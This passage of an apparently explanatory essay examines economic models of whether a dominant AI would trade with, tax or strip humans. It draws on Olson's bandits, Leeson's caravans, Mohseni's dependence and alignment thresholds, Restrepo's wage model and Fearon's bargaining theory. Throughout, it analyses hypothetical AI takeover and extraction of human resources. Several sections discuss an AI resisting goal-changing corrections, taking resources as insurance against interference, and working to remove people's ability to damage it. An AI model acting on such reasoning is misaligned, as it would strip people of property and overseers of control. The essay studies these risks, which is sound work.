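But a legal system can protect some owners and not others. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the property of wealthy merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants couldn't recover their money, and became reluctant to do business with other Portuguese merchants too. So robbing one group did damage trade for others, as Hanson's argument would predict. The seizures went on anyway, because the Inquisition kept the proceeds and the king could do little to stop it.

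A Portuguese merchant could never be sure of escaping an accusation, but AIs could adopt a rule that only humans may be robbed, which would give an AI no reason to fear for its own property. Hanson's argument is more convincing if the AIs don't trust one another to rob only humans.

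## The case that a dominant AI would tax people instead of stripping them

Hanson's pensioners are safe only while somebody stronger than their neighbours enforces the law. Thompson asks what an AI would do once nobody could enforce the law against it. He thinks it would probably not take everything, because people who expect to lose all they produce stop producing. It would gain more by taking part of their output every year.

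He develops the idea in four cases. In the first, people can punish theft. In the second they can't, but they can flee to a rival AI. In the third they have nowhere to flee, and in the fourth an AI has only one chance to rob them. The third case adapts an argument about warlords and kings from *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the economist Mancur Olson. The fourth adapts Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), about villages that dealt with armed caravans. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed Thompson's model as a rare contribution from an economist but warned against treating any single paper as conclusive.

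As before, the AI wants people's zinc, and its payoff is *S* from unpunished theft, *E* from trade and −*P* from punished theft. The later cases also use *T*, what it gets each year by taking only part of the zinc; *s*, what it gets each year after people have fled or cut back production; and *I*, what it gets by ignoring people.

| Case | AI's payoffs, best first | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
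| People can punish theft | *S* > *E* > −*P* | Trades, if it expects punishment |
| People can flee to a rival | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | Takes a part each year, if patient |
| People are trapped | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | Takes a part each year, if patient |
| The AI has one chance to take | *S* > *E* > *I* > *s* | Pays in advance, if patient |

### Punishment and escape

In the first case, a government can fine the AI, cap its electricity or cut off its internet access, but it will do so only if the theft would hurt people more than punishing it would. If punishment costs 10 and the AI has stolen zinc worth 8, the government does not punish the theft. Thompson compares this with how societies tolerate some crime. An AI could exploit that tolerance by repeatedly stealing zinc worth 8, although a government that foresaw this would have reason to punish the first theft.

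In the second case, punishment no longer works, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People stay if the local AI takes only a little each year, but if it takes everything, they leave for good with as much of their productive capacity as they can move. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", and it resembles the economist Charles Tiebout's account of towns that have to compete for residents.

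The market protects people only if some rival AI takes less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc, be kinder or be better at stealing. He also notes that the AIs might collude, which would leave people with no escape.

A further difficulty is that people, unlike mines, can move. Suppose the AI gets 100 a year by taking everything while people stay, and 40 a year by taxing them. If people can take 80% of the productive capacity with them, taking everything leaves the AI with 20 a year once they leave, so a patient AI taxes them. If they can take only 30%, the AI still gets 70 a year after they leave, so it does better by taking everything.

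Having nowhere to go has mattered for people before. According to Olson, the earliest states emerged mainly where deserts, mountains or coasts surrounded the farmland. Those barriers made borders easier to defend and left defeated tribes with few other places to live.

### Why a bandit might settle down

Olson's theory began with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but used his army to suppress other bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to bandits who robbed them and soon left, even though he robbed them continually.

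Olson argues that roving bandits destroy people's reason to produce, so there is little to steal. A stationary bandit, who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, can leave people part of what they make. They then produce more, and he collects more in tax than he could by raiding.

Olson calls this stake in a territory's output an encompassing interest. It also gives the ruler a reason to provide public goods, such as order. A ruler who gets a third of any rise in income will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar spent raises income by three dollars. Olson likens him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that hunts elk.

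The same self-interest makes the ruler raise taxes until a further rise would reduce his revenue. Suppose people would produce 160 a year untaxed, and 1.6 less for every percentage point of tax. At a rate of 50% they produce 80, and the ruler takes 40. At 40% or 60% he would get only 38.4. So he chooses 50%, and his subjects keep 40 instead of 160, though they also do less work.

### How patient the AI must be

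Thompson applies this reasoning to an AI that has people trapped. Taxing them brings in *T* every year, which is worth *T*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor. Stripping them brings in *S* at once and *s* in every later year, which is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Taxing is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by not taking everything, and the denominator is how much less it collects each year after taking everything.

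Suppose *S* is 100, with 80 from the year's output and 20 from stores. The tax *T* is 40, and *s* is 10 because people who have lost everything produce very little. The threshold is then 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would value taxing at 800 and stripping at 290. At a discount factor of 0.5, taxing would be worth 80 and stripping 110.

| Change from the example | Taxing is at least as good if *d* is at least |
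|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| There is ten times as much to seize (*S* = 1,000) | 0.97 |
| The tax brings in 20 | 0.89 |
| The yearly take after seizure is 30 | 0.86 |
| The yearly take after seizure is 39 | 0.98 |
| The yearly take after seizure is 40 or more | no value below 1 |

A threshold of 0.67 looks easy to meet. The AI only has to value next year's zinc two-thirds as much as this year's, and Thompson expects it to be far more patient than that because a digital mind has backups and no natural lifespan.

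But a risk that the income will end early has the same effect as impatience, as in Salib and Goldstein's game. Olson observes that when war makes borders uncertain, a king plans less far ahead for any particular territory, even if he is sure of ruling somewhere. If the AI had a 40% chance of losing its subjects each year, its discount factor could not exceed 0.6, and in the example it would strip them.

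Good investments elsewhere have the same effect. If an AI could use what it seized to double its capital in a year, income a year from now would be worth half as much to it as income today, however long it expected to live. In the example, stripping becomes the AI's better choice once its capital can grow by more than 50% a year, unless the tax grows too. This is a serious problem for Thompson's argument, because a superintelligence might well expand faster than the people it taxed.

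Economists have found a similar result for wild animals and plants. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that a sole owner, who doesn't have to race others to harvest a stock, can still profit most by harvesting it to extinction. This happens when the stock starts out small enough and the discount rate exceeds the stock's growth potential. If a species needs some minimum number to survive, extinction can be the most profitable choice at any discount rate.

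Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since these would be less likely to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson uses his condition to object that a short-sighted AI would have no reason to preserve its tax base, so it would take resources in the most harmful way.

He is right about a short-sighted AI that already has the power to take everything. But the proposal is meant to stop AIs from gaining that power, and an AI that cared only about this week would have little reason to spend years acquiring it. His warning is most relevant if people put such an AI in charge themselves, or if it could gain power very quickly some other way.

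### What people would get

The dominant AI never trades in Thompson's second and third cases, however patient it is. He ranks *E* below *T* because the AI can tax people to get their zinc without paying for it. He even ranks *E* below *s*, so the AI would rather rob people who had almost stopped producing than pay people who were still producing. A patient AI keeps people alive and working, but gives them nothing for the zinc they hand over.

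Thompson assumes this ranking, which may be too pessimistic. People produce more when they keep the proceeds. If the AI could buy 100 units of zinc with services it valued at 50 units, it would gain 50 units, compared with 40 from the tax. Trade could then be the AI's best choice even though it was strong enough to tax people.

People could also gain from Olson's public goods. If the AI's technology made them five times as productive, they would produce 400 at a tax rate of 50% and keep 200, more than the 160 they had before the AI arrived. Thompson says that an AI might nurture people for its own benefit, but in his payoffs taxation always makes them worse off, and the AI chooses the rate.

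Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the same case. An AI that owned people's output would still give them food, medical care and education if that raised what it could extract over time. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty.

An AI's interest in taxing people would protect them only weakly. It would not rule out cruelty that raises output, or neglect of people too old or ill to produce more than they consume. In Olson's account, hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because a captive produced too little beyond his own subsistence to be worth guarding. An AI that had as little to gain from people's output might leave them alone, as the hunter-gatherers left their neighbours, or it might want their land.

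Thompson's most hopeful suggestion is that an AI might bind itself by committing to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair procedure before taking anything. People who felt secure would invest more and produce more zinc. If fear of a sudden seizure cut output from 80 to 60, a 50% tax would bring in 30 a year, and a believable promise would raise that to 40.

It would be hard for the AI to make people believe its promise. Olson says an autocrat's promises are "never completely credible", because no judge in the country can overrule him. A court that could hold the AI to its promise would put people back in Thompson's first case. An AI might be able to prove more about its own future behaviour than a king can, for example by letting people inspect how it works. But people would have to understand the proof, and the AI would have to be unable to change itself afterwards.

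### Paying for goods that don't exist yet

The AI has no tax base to protect if it has no future stake in people. Thompson imagines many powerful AIs, each with so little control over people's zinc that it gets only one chance to take it. He takes his solution from Leeson, who studied trade in nineteenth-century west central Africa.

In Leeson's model, a village can neither fight off a caravan nor run from it. It controls only how much it produces. If it builds up a stock of ivory, rubber and wax to sell, the caravan steals the stock. The village can keep the caravan away by producing just enough to live on, because robbing it is then not worth the journey, but this leaves it poor.

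Credit lets it escape that choice. The caravan pays on its first visit, when there is almost nothing to steal, and returns to collect after the village has produced what it owes. This requires no reputation or long relationship, because the caravan takes what little a village has if it fails to deliver.

In Thompson's version, people threaten to produce only for subsistence unless the AI pays in advance. The AI can pay and wait for *E*, or ignore them and get *I* immediately. The AI pays if *d*, which now covers the wait for delivery, is at least *I*/*E*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, the threshold is 0.6.

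People receive their highest payoff in this case, which seems inconsistent with Thompson's statement that they fare worse in each successive case. How well they would do depends on the price. Leeson notes that a caravan with a monopoly could in principle pay villagers barely more than they would get by refusing to trade.

The arrangement also needs a payment that the stronger side can't take back. Leeson's villagers asked for things they would soon use up, such as alcohol and tobacco. An AI could pay for zinc with medical treatment, but if it paid with machines, it could seize the machines along with the zinc.

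Wealth that people can't avoid holding is a harder problem. Villages that kept much of their wealth in livestock or slaves could not make themselves poor enough to be safe. In Leeson's model, if robbing such a village brings in *W*, and *W* is more than the caravan would get by staying at home, the caravan trades only when *d* is at least *W*/*E*. With *E* at 50 and *W* at 45, the threshold rises to 0.9. If *W* is 60, the caravan robs the village however patient it is. People today own cities, power stations and farmland, which they could not hide or run down without ruining themselves.

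Vulnerable villages could charge patient caravans a fee before trading, to help cover their losses to impatient ones. A caravan would pay at most *dE* − *W*, which is 2.5 when *E* is 50, *W* is 45 and the discount factor *d* is 0.95. This maximum falls as *W*, the wealth exposed to theft, rises, so the fee gives less help to villages with more to lose.

Thompson's ranking of *I* above *s* is also doubtful for an AI. A caravan did better by staying at home than by robbing a poor village because the journey used up time and supplies. An AI that already controlled the area would not need to make a journey. In the two previous cases, Thompson ranked robbing unproductive people above trading with them. If he had kept that ranking here, the AI would rob them even at subsistence, and their threat to stop producing would fail.

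Finally, an AI that pays in advance has to be there to collect the zinc when it is ready. An AI with a weak hold on the territory may not be, and a rival might steal the zinc first. Leeson thinks this risk was small for caravans, because a thief would have had to know when the goods were ready and caravans had reason to protect villages that owed them goods. Superintelligent rivals would probably find out the delivery date more easily.

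### When the AI can work the mine itself

Both the tax and the credit arrangement depend on the AI needing people to produce the zinc. The ivory, rubber and wax in Leeson's account were already in the forest, but caravans relied on villagers to collect them. An AI with its own mining machines could dig up the zinc without human help.

With that change, *s* is what the AI's machines get from the seized land each year, after their upkeep, and no longer depends on how much people produce after losing everything. The threshold in Thompson's condition is exactly 1 if *s* equals *T*, and above 1 if *s* is larger. In both cases, no discount factor below 1 makes taxing the better choice.

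Even a very patient AI can then gain more by stripping people than by taxing them. If the machines produce 70 a year, for example, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would value taxing at 4,000 and stripping at 7,030. This contradicts Thompson's argument that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

The machines don't have to be as productive as the people they replace. Taxed people make 80 a year, but the AI receives only 40, because it has to leave them a reason to keep working. Machines that yielded 40 a year after upkeep would therefore end the AI's incentive to tax people. Mohseni models the same dependence with a number for the AI's independence, which is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep if people no longer got enough to go on working.

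Thompson's defence is comparative advantage. Like Smith, he expects the AI to leave the mining to people because its computing would be worth more elsewhere. This is a fair point about how to calculate *s*. If machines would mine 80 units a year but use computing worth 50 elsewhere, *s* is only 30 and the threshold is 0.86. The AI would still tax people if it were patient enough.

But the defence works only if computing stays scarce after the seizure and mining uses a lot of it. By then the AI would have people's land and electricity, which it could use to build more computing. A superintelligence could also probably leave a mine to much simpler machines, and then *s* would be close to what those machines dug up.

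The damage caused by seizing property might protect people for longer. Thompson notes that a violent seizure could permanently reduce what land, labour and machines produce. If taking a mine meant wrecking it, *s* would stay low until the AI had rebuilt it, and rebuilding would also take resources. This protects owners of fragile factories more than owners of fields.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI, but he assumes it would have little interest in what people own and might hurt them, but only by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But the AI could take anything it wanted that they already had, so the payment would have to be something it wanted that only people could make, or that they could destroy before the AI took it.

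An AI that profits from taxing people today may later strip them instead. As its machines improve, *s* rises towards *T*, and a very patient AI switches from taxing to stripping when the two are almost equal. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the other numbers unchanged, it switches when the machines yield more than 39.4 a year. Until then, people would see an AI that collected a steady tax and protected them from theft by others.

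## Whether a stronger party still needs what people supply

Smith's argument about jobs, Salib and Goldstein's about contracts and Thompson's about tax all assume that an AI loses something when people stop working. Defenders of trade mostly expect that loss to stay large for a long time, while critics expect it to shrink towards nothing. Mohseni has worked out how large the loss would have to be for both people and the AI to gain.

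### How much an AI would have to depend on people

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The human resource share is the part people get. If this share is too small to keep people productive, the AI has to do without their labour and institutions. The AI's independence is the fraction of its productivity, or output per unit of resources, that it would keep without them. An AI with an independence of 0.7 would lose 30% of its productivity, so its dependence is 0.3.

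Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. People could then live as well as they did before AI with a 0.2 share of the resources. Suppose also that they need a 0.1 share to stay productive, and that the AI could make 100 units of whatever it wants if it had all the resources and full human cooperation. The table shows how much the AI makes alone and how much it makes after leaving people a share.

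| The AI's independence | Alone | Leaving people 0.1 | Leaving people 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.85 | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 90 | 80 |

At an independence of 0.7, the AI can leave people a little more than 0.2 and still make more than it would alone, so both sides can gain. At 0.85, it can still gain from people's work, but only if they get less than 0.15, which makes them poorer than they were before AI. At 0.95, it does better without people's work.

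An AI that doesn't care about people will never leave them a share larger than its dependence on them. Both sides can therefore gain only if its independence is below 1 minus the larger of the two shares. In this example, that limit is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. If people needed a share of 0.3 to stay productive, the limit would be 0.7, because the AI would have to leave them 0.3 to get any work from them.

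Comparative advantage shows only that independence is below 1. If independence is between 0.8 and 1, people still add to what the AI makes, but the AI has no reason to accept a deal that restores what they had.

The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit. An AI ten times as capable would make ten times as much with people and ten times as much without them, so every comparison in the table would be the same. A very capable AI could still need people to build its chips or repair its power stations. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't try to prove, that independence will rise with capability. Independence would be complete once AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Even below the limit, people might get a poor deal, because the terms also depend on bargaining power.

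### When people can also do damage

People have a second kind of leverage if they can hurt the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and people's full cooperation. The AI will accept terms that restore people's old position only if its dependence on people plus the damage exceeds the share people need.

Suppose the AI's independence is 0.9, so that it would make 90 units alone, and people could destroy 15 of them. If bargaining broke down, the AI would have 75 units left, so it would rather leave people a share of 0.22 and keep 78. Without the threat, it would refuse that division because it could make 90 alone.

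But the AI would prefer a world without people, where it would make 90, so Mohseni doesn't count this as a mutually beneficial relationship. The relationship also gives the AI a reason to work on removing people's ability to do damage.

A fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI becomes more capable. If people can destroy 30 units of output, they can destroy 30% of what an AI with a capability of 100 could make, but only 3% of what an AI with a capability of 1,000 could make. In the example, a fully independent AI would restore people's position only if they could destroy more than 20% of what it could make.

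Some threats would grow with the AI, though. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple advanced chip production. It would take away a proportion of the AI's future output rather than a fixed amount, and it would remain a serious threat as long as the AI needed the chip factories and people could still reach them.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't damage it, every unit of resources they hold is a loss to its goal. It will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Mohseni calls this care alignment and measures it as a weight between 0 and 1. An AI with an alignment of 0.6 puts a weight of 0.6 on people's welfare and 0.4 on its own goal.

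In the example, people's welfare before AI was about 0.63 on the model's scale. Restoring it takes a fifth of the resources, with which an AI with a capability of 10 could have made 2 units of what it wants. The AI gains by leaving people that share only if

alignment × 0.63 > (1 − alignment) × 2

so its alignment has to be above about 0.76. An AI with a capability of 100 would give up 20 units, and would need an alignment above 0.97. These are minimums that apply however the two sides bargain. If the AI could dictate the terms, it would need about 0.84 and 0.98.

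These figures are meaningful only in the model's units. Human welfare and paperclips have no common scale, so somebody has to decide how much of one equals a given amount of the other. If people's welfare before AI were measured in units a tenth of the size, it would be 6.3 instead of 0.63, and the minimums would be 0.24 and 0.76 for the same people and the same AI. So a measured alignment of 0.8 would not be enough to conclude that an AI was safe.

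With any fixed units, the minimum rises towards 1 as capability grows, but only if the AI's goal has no upper limit. Extra resources must keep becoming more valuable to the AI compared with their value to people. Mohseni tested how much this premise matters by running 16,384 combinations of assumptions with and without it. About 42% of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did otherwise. The 42% reflects the ranges he chose, so it isn't a probability.

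If there are many AIs, the caring ones also have to survive competition. An AI that leaves people a fifth of its resources has less to grow with than one that leaves them nothing. In Mohseni's model, where AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, uncaring AIs spread unless expected penalties take at least a fifth of their resources. Monitors that caught 30% of uncaring AIs and confiscated half the resources of each one caught would impose an average loss of 15%, which is too little to stop them from spreading.

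### How people could lose out without theft

An independent AI could make people poorer without robbing them, through lower wages and higher prices for land and energy.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy where AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Econlib notes of his work that people's earnings are limited by the cost of the computing that could replace them.

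Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential work for people. If only people did some essential work, its output would stay fixed while the output of everything else grew with computing power, and this would limit the economy's growth. AI therefore ends up doing some of every essential task. AI's costs then set the price, as the larger country's costs do in Deardorff's account of trade.

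People's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. On those figures, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power.

Workers in this economy receive everything they add, so the owners of computing power would earn the same income if the workers disappeared. The stronger side's gains from trade, *G* in the inequality that compares trading with taking, would be zero even though people still had jobs.

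A tiny share of a huge economy could still provide a good living, and Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would not accept less. But the zone would need land and energy, and if these are scarce, it would have to compete for them with the AI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this but argues that AI would help expand the supply of both. Neil Thompson (not the Thompson of the zinc model), Lashkari and Maghzian are less confident in *Discussion* (2025), a response to his paper. They point out that his results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

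In one simulation from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, affects wages. The resource's owners receive a tenth of all income. Wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

Their equations also show who gains. Suppose machines can do any further work as well as people can, and their numbers grow until the combined workforce is ten times as large. If land makes up the fixed tenth, output and land rent both rise about eightfold while wages fall by about a fifth, so a day's pay rents only a tenth as much land as before. That could ruin a tenant farmer despite the growth in output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) likewise warns that necessities could become unaffordable while total production grows.

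It is very uncertain how soon wages could fall below what people need to live on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett for a 33% chance within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. It attributes these odds to economic models, but they also depend on somebody's judgement of how likely the models' assumptions are.

The near-term forecasts are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay for cognitive work in 2030 is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and output is 32% higher. That drop would be painful for many workers, but it would leave pay far above starvation level.

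Falling computing costs could change this quickly, however. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $1,300 in computing today would cost $100 next year and less than $8 the year after. The measurements come from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so they may not apply to plumbing or nursing.

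People who own land or shares could do well even if wages collapsed. Restrepo notes that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, likewise expect other income to leave most people much better off. But people who own nothing get no rent, and owners can count on their income only while their property is secure.

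Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider what would happen if AIs managed their own wealth and respected human property. The human and AI economies would grow side by side, and the human share of the total would gradually vanish. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all capital and theirs grows by 20% a year, while people's grows by 3%. AIs would own half after about 30 years and 99% after about 60. By then people would have nearly six times as much capital as they started with, so a vanishing share isn't necessarily a loss. But Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet might conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that a sufficiently capable AI might then stop respecting human property.

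### Horses and other replaceable partners

American horses had been useful for centuries, but they fared no better than Britain's. Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, horses never owned themselves, so their fate doesn't refute the theorem. It is still evidence about dependence, because owners had kept large numbers of horses mainly for their work. Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, but that helps only if there are jobs that machines don't do more cheaply.

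Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and nearly all complex cells still have them. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had been doing. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. People hoping for a partnership with AI presumably don't want the second kind.

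A partner can also be replaced by others of the same kind. Suppose an AI can't run its power station without human engineers, but ten towns could each supply them and it needs only one. The towns will underbid one another until the winner gets no more than it would have had without the contract. If towns without a contract lose land to the AI, the winner also ends up worse off than it was before the AI arrived. In Mohseni's model, this happens however much the AI depends on the engineers. The towns could avoid it by bargaining together.

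Competition among AIs helps people. If several AIs want the same engineers, they will bid up people's share, but only as far as the AIs depend on people. At an independence of 0.7, people's share could rise to 0.3 of the resources. The winning AI would then gain nothing from hiring them, so the best terms people can get also leave the AI with the least to lose by ending the deal.

Small groups that control something irreplaceable can do much better than everybody else. Mohseni gives an example in which 5% of people control what the AI depends on, such as chip production. They stay better off than they were before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if it doesn't care about them at all. The other 95% need the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has a weaker bargaining position and more to lose in a conflict.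 With the small group's advantages, the majority would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. Still, an AI could depend on a few chip makers and almost no one else.

### Will there be new work?

The economist Luis Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that people would become like horses only if AI worked without human involvement, there was more computing power than useful problems to spend it on, and new problems were too expensive to set up.

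Setting up a problem means turning a vague need into a task that an AI can attempt, with the right data and a way to check the result. Suppose solving a problem is worth $100 and an AI succeeds 80% of the time. If setup costs $50, the expected profit is $30 before paying for computing. Firms will keep setting up problems until they have used up the spare computing power and its price has risen to $30 per problem. People then earn something because their work saves computing. If setup costs $90, firms won't set up new problems, and workers less able than the AI lose their jobs.

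Garicano points to radiology as a case where AI wasn't autonomous. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI had beaten them on some benchmarks. In 2025, demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. Unusual cases and legal liability had kept a person involved in every diagnosis.

This is a good reason to doubt that jobs will disappear as soon as AI passes a test, but a much weaker reason to expect that people will always earn a living. Garicano's model shows that wages stay above zero, but not that they cover food and rent. It also leaves out land and energy, which people and machines could compete for.

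Korinek and Suh raise a further doubt about new jobs. A job such as writing instructions for AI systems may be new, but its mental steps are familiar: deciding what you want, reading the output and judging whether it is good enough. If machines can do all the steps, they can do any new job made of them. In a scenario where machines take 20 years to master every step, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. But wages could rise forever if human work has no upper limit to its complexity, enough hard tasks remain and no fixed resource becomes a constraint. In another scenario, wages collapse in an early wave of automation and start to recover around the ninth year.

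People might also keep some work because automating it isn't worthwhile. Restrepo distinguishes work that growth requires, such as producing energy, from work that the economy could keep growing without, which might include hospitality and crafts. Machines may never take over some of the second group, and Fortune (2026) reported this finding as a reason why most human work would survive. But in Restrepo's model, this work survives because people already do it so cheaply that replacing them would waste computing power, and the AI economy would lose very little if they stopped doing it.

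Work that customers value because a human does it is harder to replace. Neil Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since people watch sport partly for the human struggle. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages can keep growing even when machines could do every job. Both arguments depend on the customers being people, since an AI that wants zinc has no use for a human priest. People who sell such services only to one another must still obtain land and energy.

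### Limited goals and cheaper people

An AI with a limited goal might have all the resources it can use and no reason to take more. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that such an AI would have little reason to harm people who want only goods and services, because satisfying them would take few resources.

People may also want to be able to correct the AI, but it has a reason to resist corrections that would change its goal. Suppose people care equally about consumption and control, the AI dictates the terms, and it has fully achieved its goal. Under Mohseni's formula, the AI would need an alignment of at least 0.5 to accept corrections that succeed half the time, and at least 0.67 to accept corrections that always succeed. More effective oversight would therefore require a more caring AI. Even an AI with a limited goal could take extra resources as insurance against failure or interference.

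Growth is the other hope. As an AI economy grew, people would need a smaller share of what it owned, so the AI would not have to care about them as much. If the AI's capability rose from 10 to 100 while the share people needed fell from 20% to 2%, the minimum alignment would stay at 0.76 instead of rising to 0.97.

An AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to support them just because doing so takes a tiny share of its resources. Suppose its resources could run a million units of computing. People's work saves it 100 units, but the land and energy that support them could run 300. Supporting them leaves the AI 200 units worse off, or 0.02% of the total. If its resources grow tenfold, the loss falls to 0.002% of the total but is still 200 units.

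The AI would decide differently only if people's work became more valuable or people needed fewer resources. If the resources that support people could run only 50 units, the AI would gain 50 by keeping the people. Technology will probably reduce the land and energy a person needs, although Mohseni thinks there is a limit. But better chips would run more computing on the same electricity, and better software would do a person's job with less computing. Both would give an AI that wanted only people's work less reason to keep them.

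An AI that no longer needed people could also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing, provided the AI could get everything it wanted without using anything of theirs. Growiec and colleagues mention that an AI economy might operate entirely in space, where it wouldn't compete with people for land. But it would almost certainly have to build its first factories on Earth.

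## Whether a peaceful bargain protects the weaker side

An AI strong enough to take what people own would probably still lose something in the attempt, so some people conclude that it would make a deal instead. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, an online discussion, includes the reply that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade between rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate.

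Fighting is wasteful, but a deal that avoids it can still leave the weaker side with much less than it had before.

### What each side would accept

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. He shows that both sides would always prefer some division to war if they agree on each side's odds of winning, don't enjoy gambling and can divide what they are arguing over.

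Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100. The stronger side would win everything in 90% of fights, and a fight would cost each side 5. On average, the stronger side would get 85 by fighting and the weaker side would get 5. Any deal that gives the weaker side between 5 and 15 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

The range doesn't depend on who initially owned the resources. If the weaker side held 40, the stronger side had only 60 and could expect 85 from a war, so its threat to attack is believable. The weaker side gives up at least 25, and perhaps 35, without a war. An outsider would see two parties at peace under an agreement they had both accepted. Peace is therefore not evidence that the stronger side gained more from trade than it could have by taking.

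*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes a similar outcome for states racing to build AI, in which a peaceful deal would split the stakes roughly in proportion to military strength.

The table shows how the range changes. A fight costs the weaker side 5 in every row.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Cost of a fight to the stronger side | Least the weaker side would accept | Most it could keep |
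|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 90% | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| 99% | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bargain does protect a weaker side that owns very little. If the weaker side had held only 12 in the original example, the stronger side would have had 88 and would have done worse by attacking. This helps Barnett's case, since he expects people to own a small part of a very large economy. But if the stronger side had a 99% chance of winning, the weaker side could not keep even 12.

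Trade widens the range of deals that both sides would accept rather than fight, and it does so in both directions. Suppose each side also gains 10 from trade, which a war would end. The stronger side would now let the weaker side keep up to 25 rather than fight. But the weaker side also has more to lose from a war, so it would accept a deal that left it with none of the disputed resources.

Where the deal falls within the range depends on bargaining power, which includes patience and the ability to commit first. In the original example, peace saves 10 in total. A stronger side that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can keep all of that saving and leave the weaker side with barely more than 5.

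Mohseni finds that this can happen even to people whose work an AI badly needs. In the earlier example from his model, people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and a tenth to stay productive. Suppose they would lose half their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them a tenth to keep them working, which would leave their welfare about 38% lower than before AI. This holds even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

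Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions about people and an uncaring AI. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off than without each other. The two sides reached such a division in only 37%, and Mohseni attributes the difference to the AI's bargaining power.

### Disagreeing about the odds

Rational parties can fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If the stronger side puts its chance of winning at 90% and the weaker side thinks it is only 70%, the stronger side will demand at least 85 and the weaker side at least 25, so no division of 100 satisfies both.

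Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, and proving that strength can reduce it. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Japanese leaders knew more than the Russians did about how well Japan's army could fight, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs. Nobody can convert a multiple-choice test score into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Some people may also refuse to believe that an AI could resist them. He limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger one would lose so little by fighting that it would have hardly any reason to bargain.

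Goldstein recommends better measurement of what AIs can do. That would make war less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily get people better terms. In the example, a weaker side that learned its true chance of winning was 10% would stop insisting on 25 and might settle for 5.

### Promises after power has shifted

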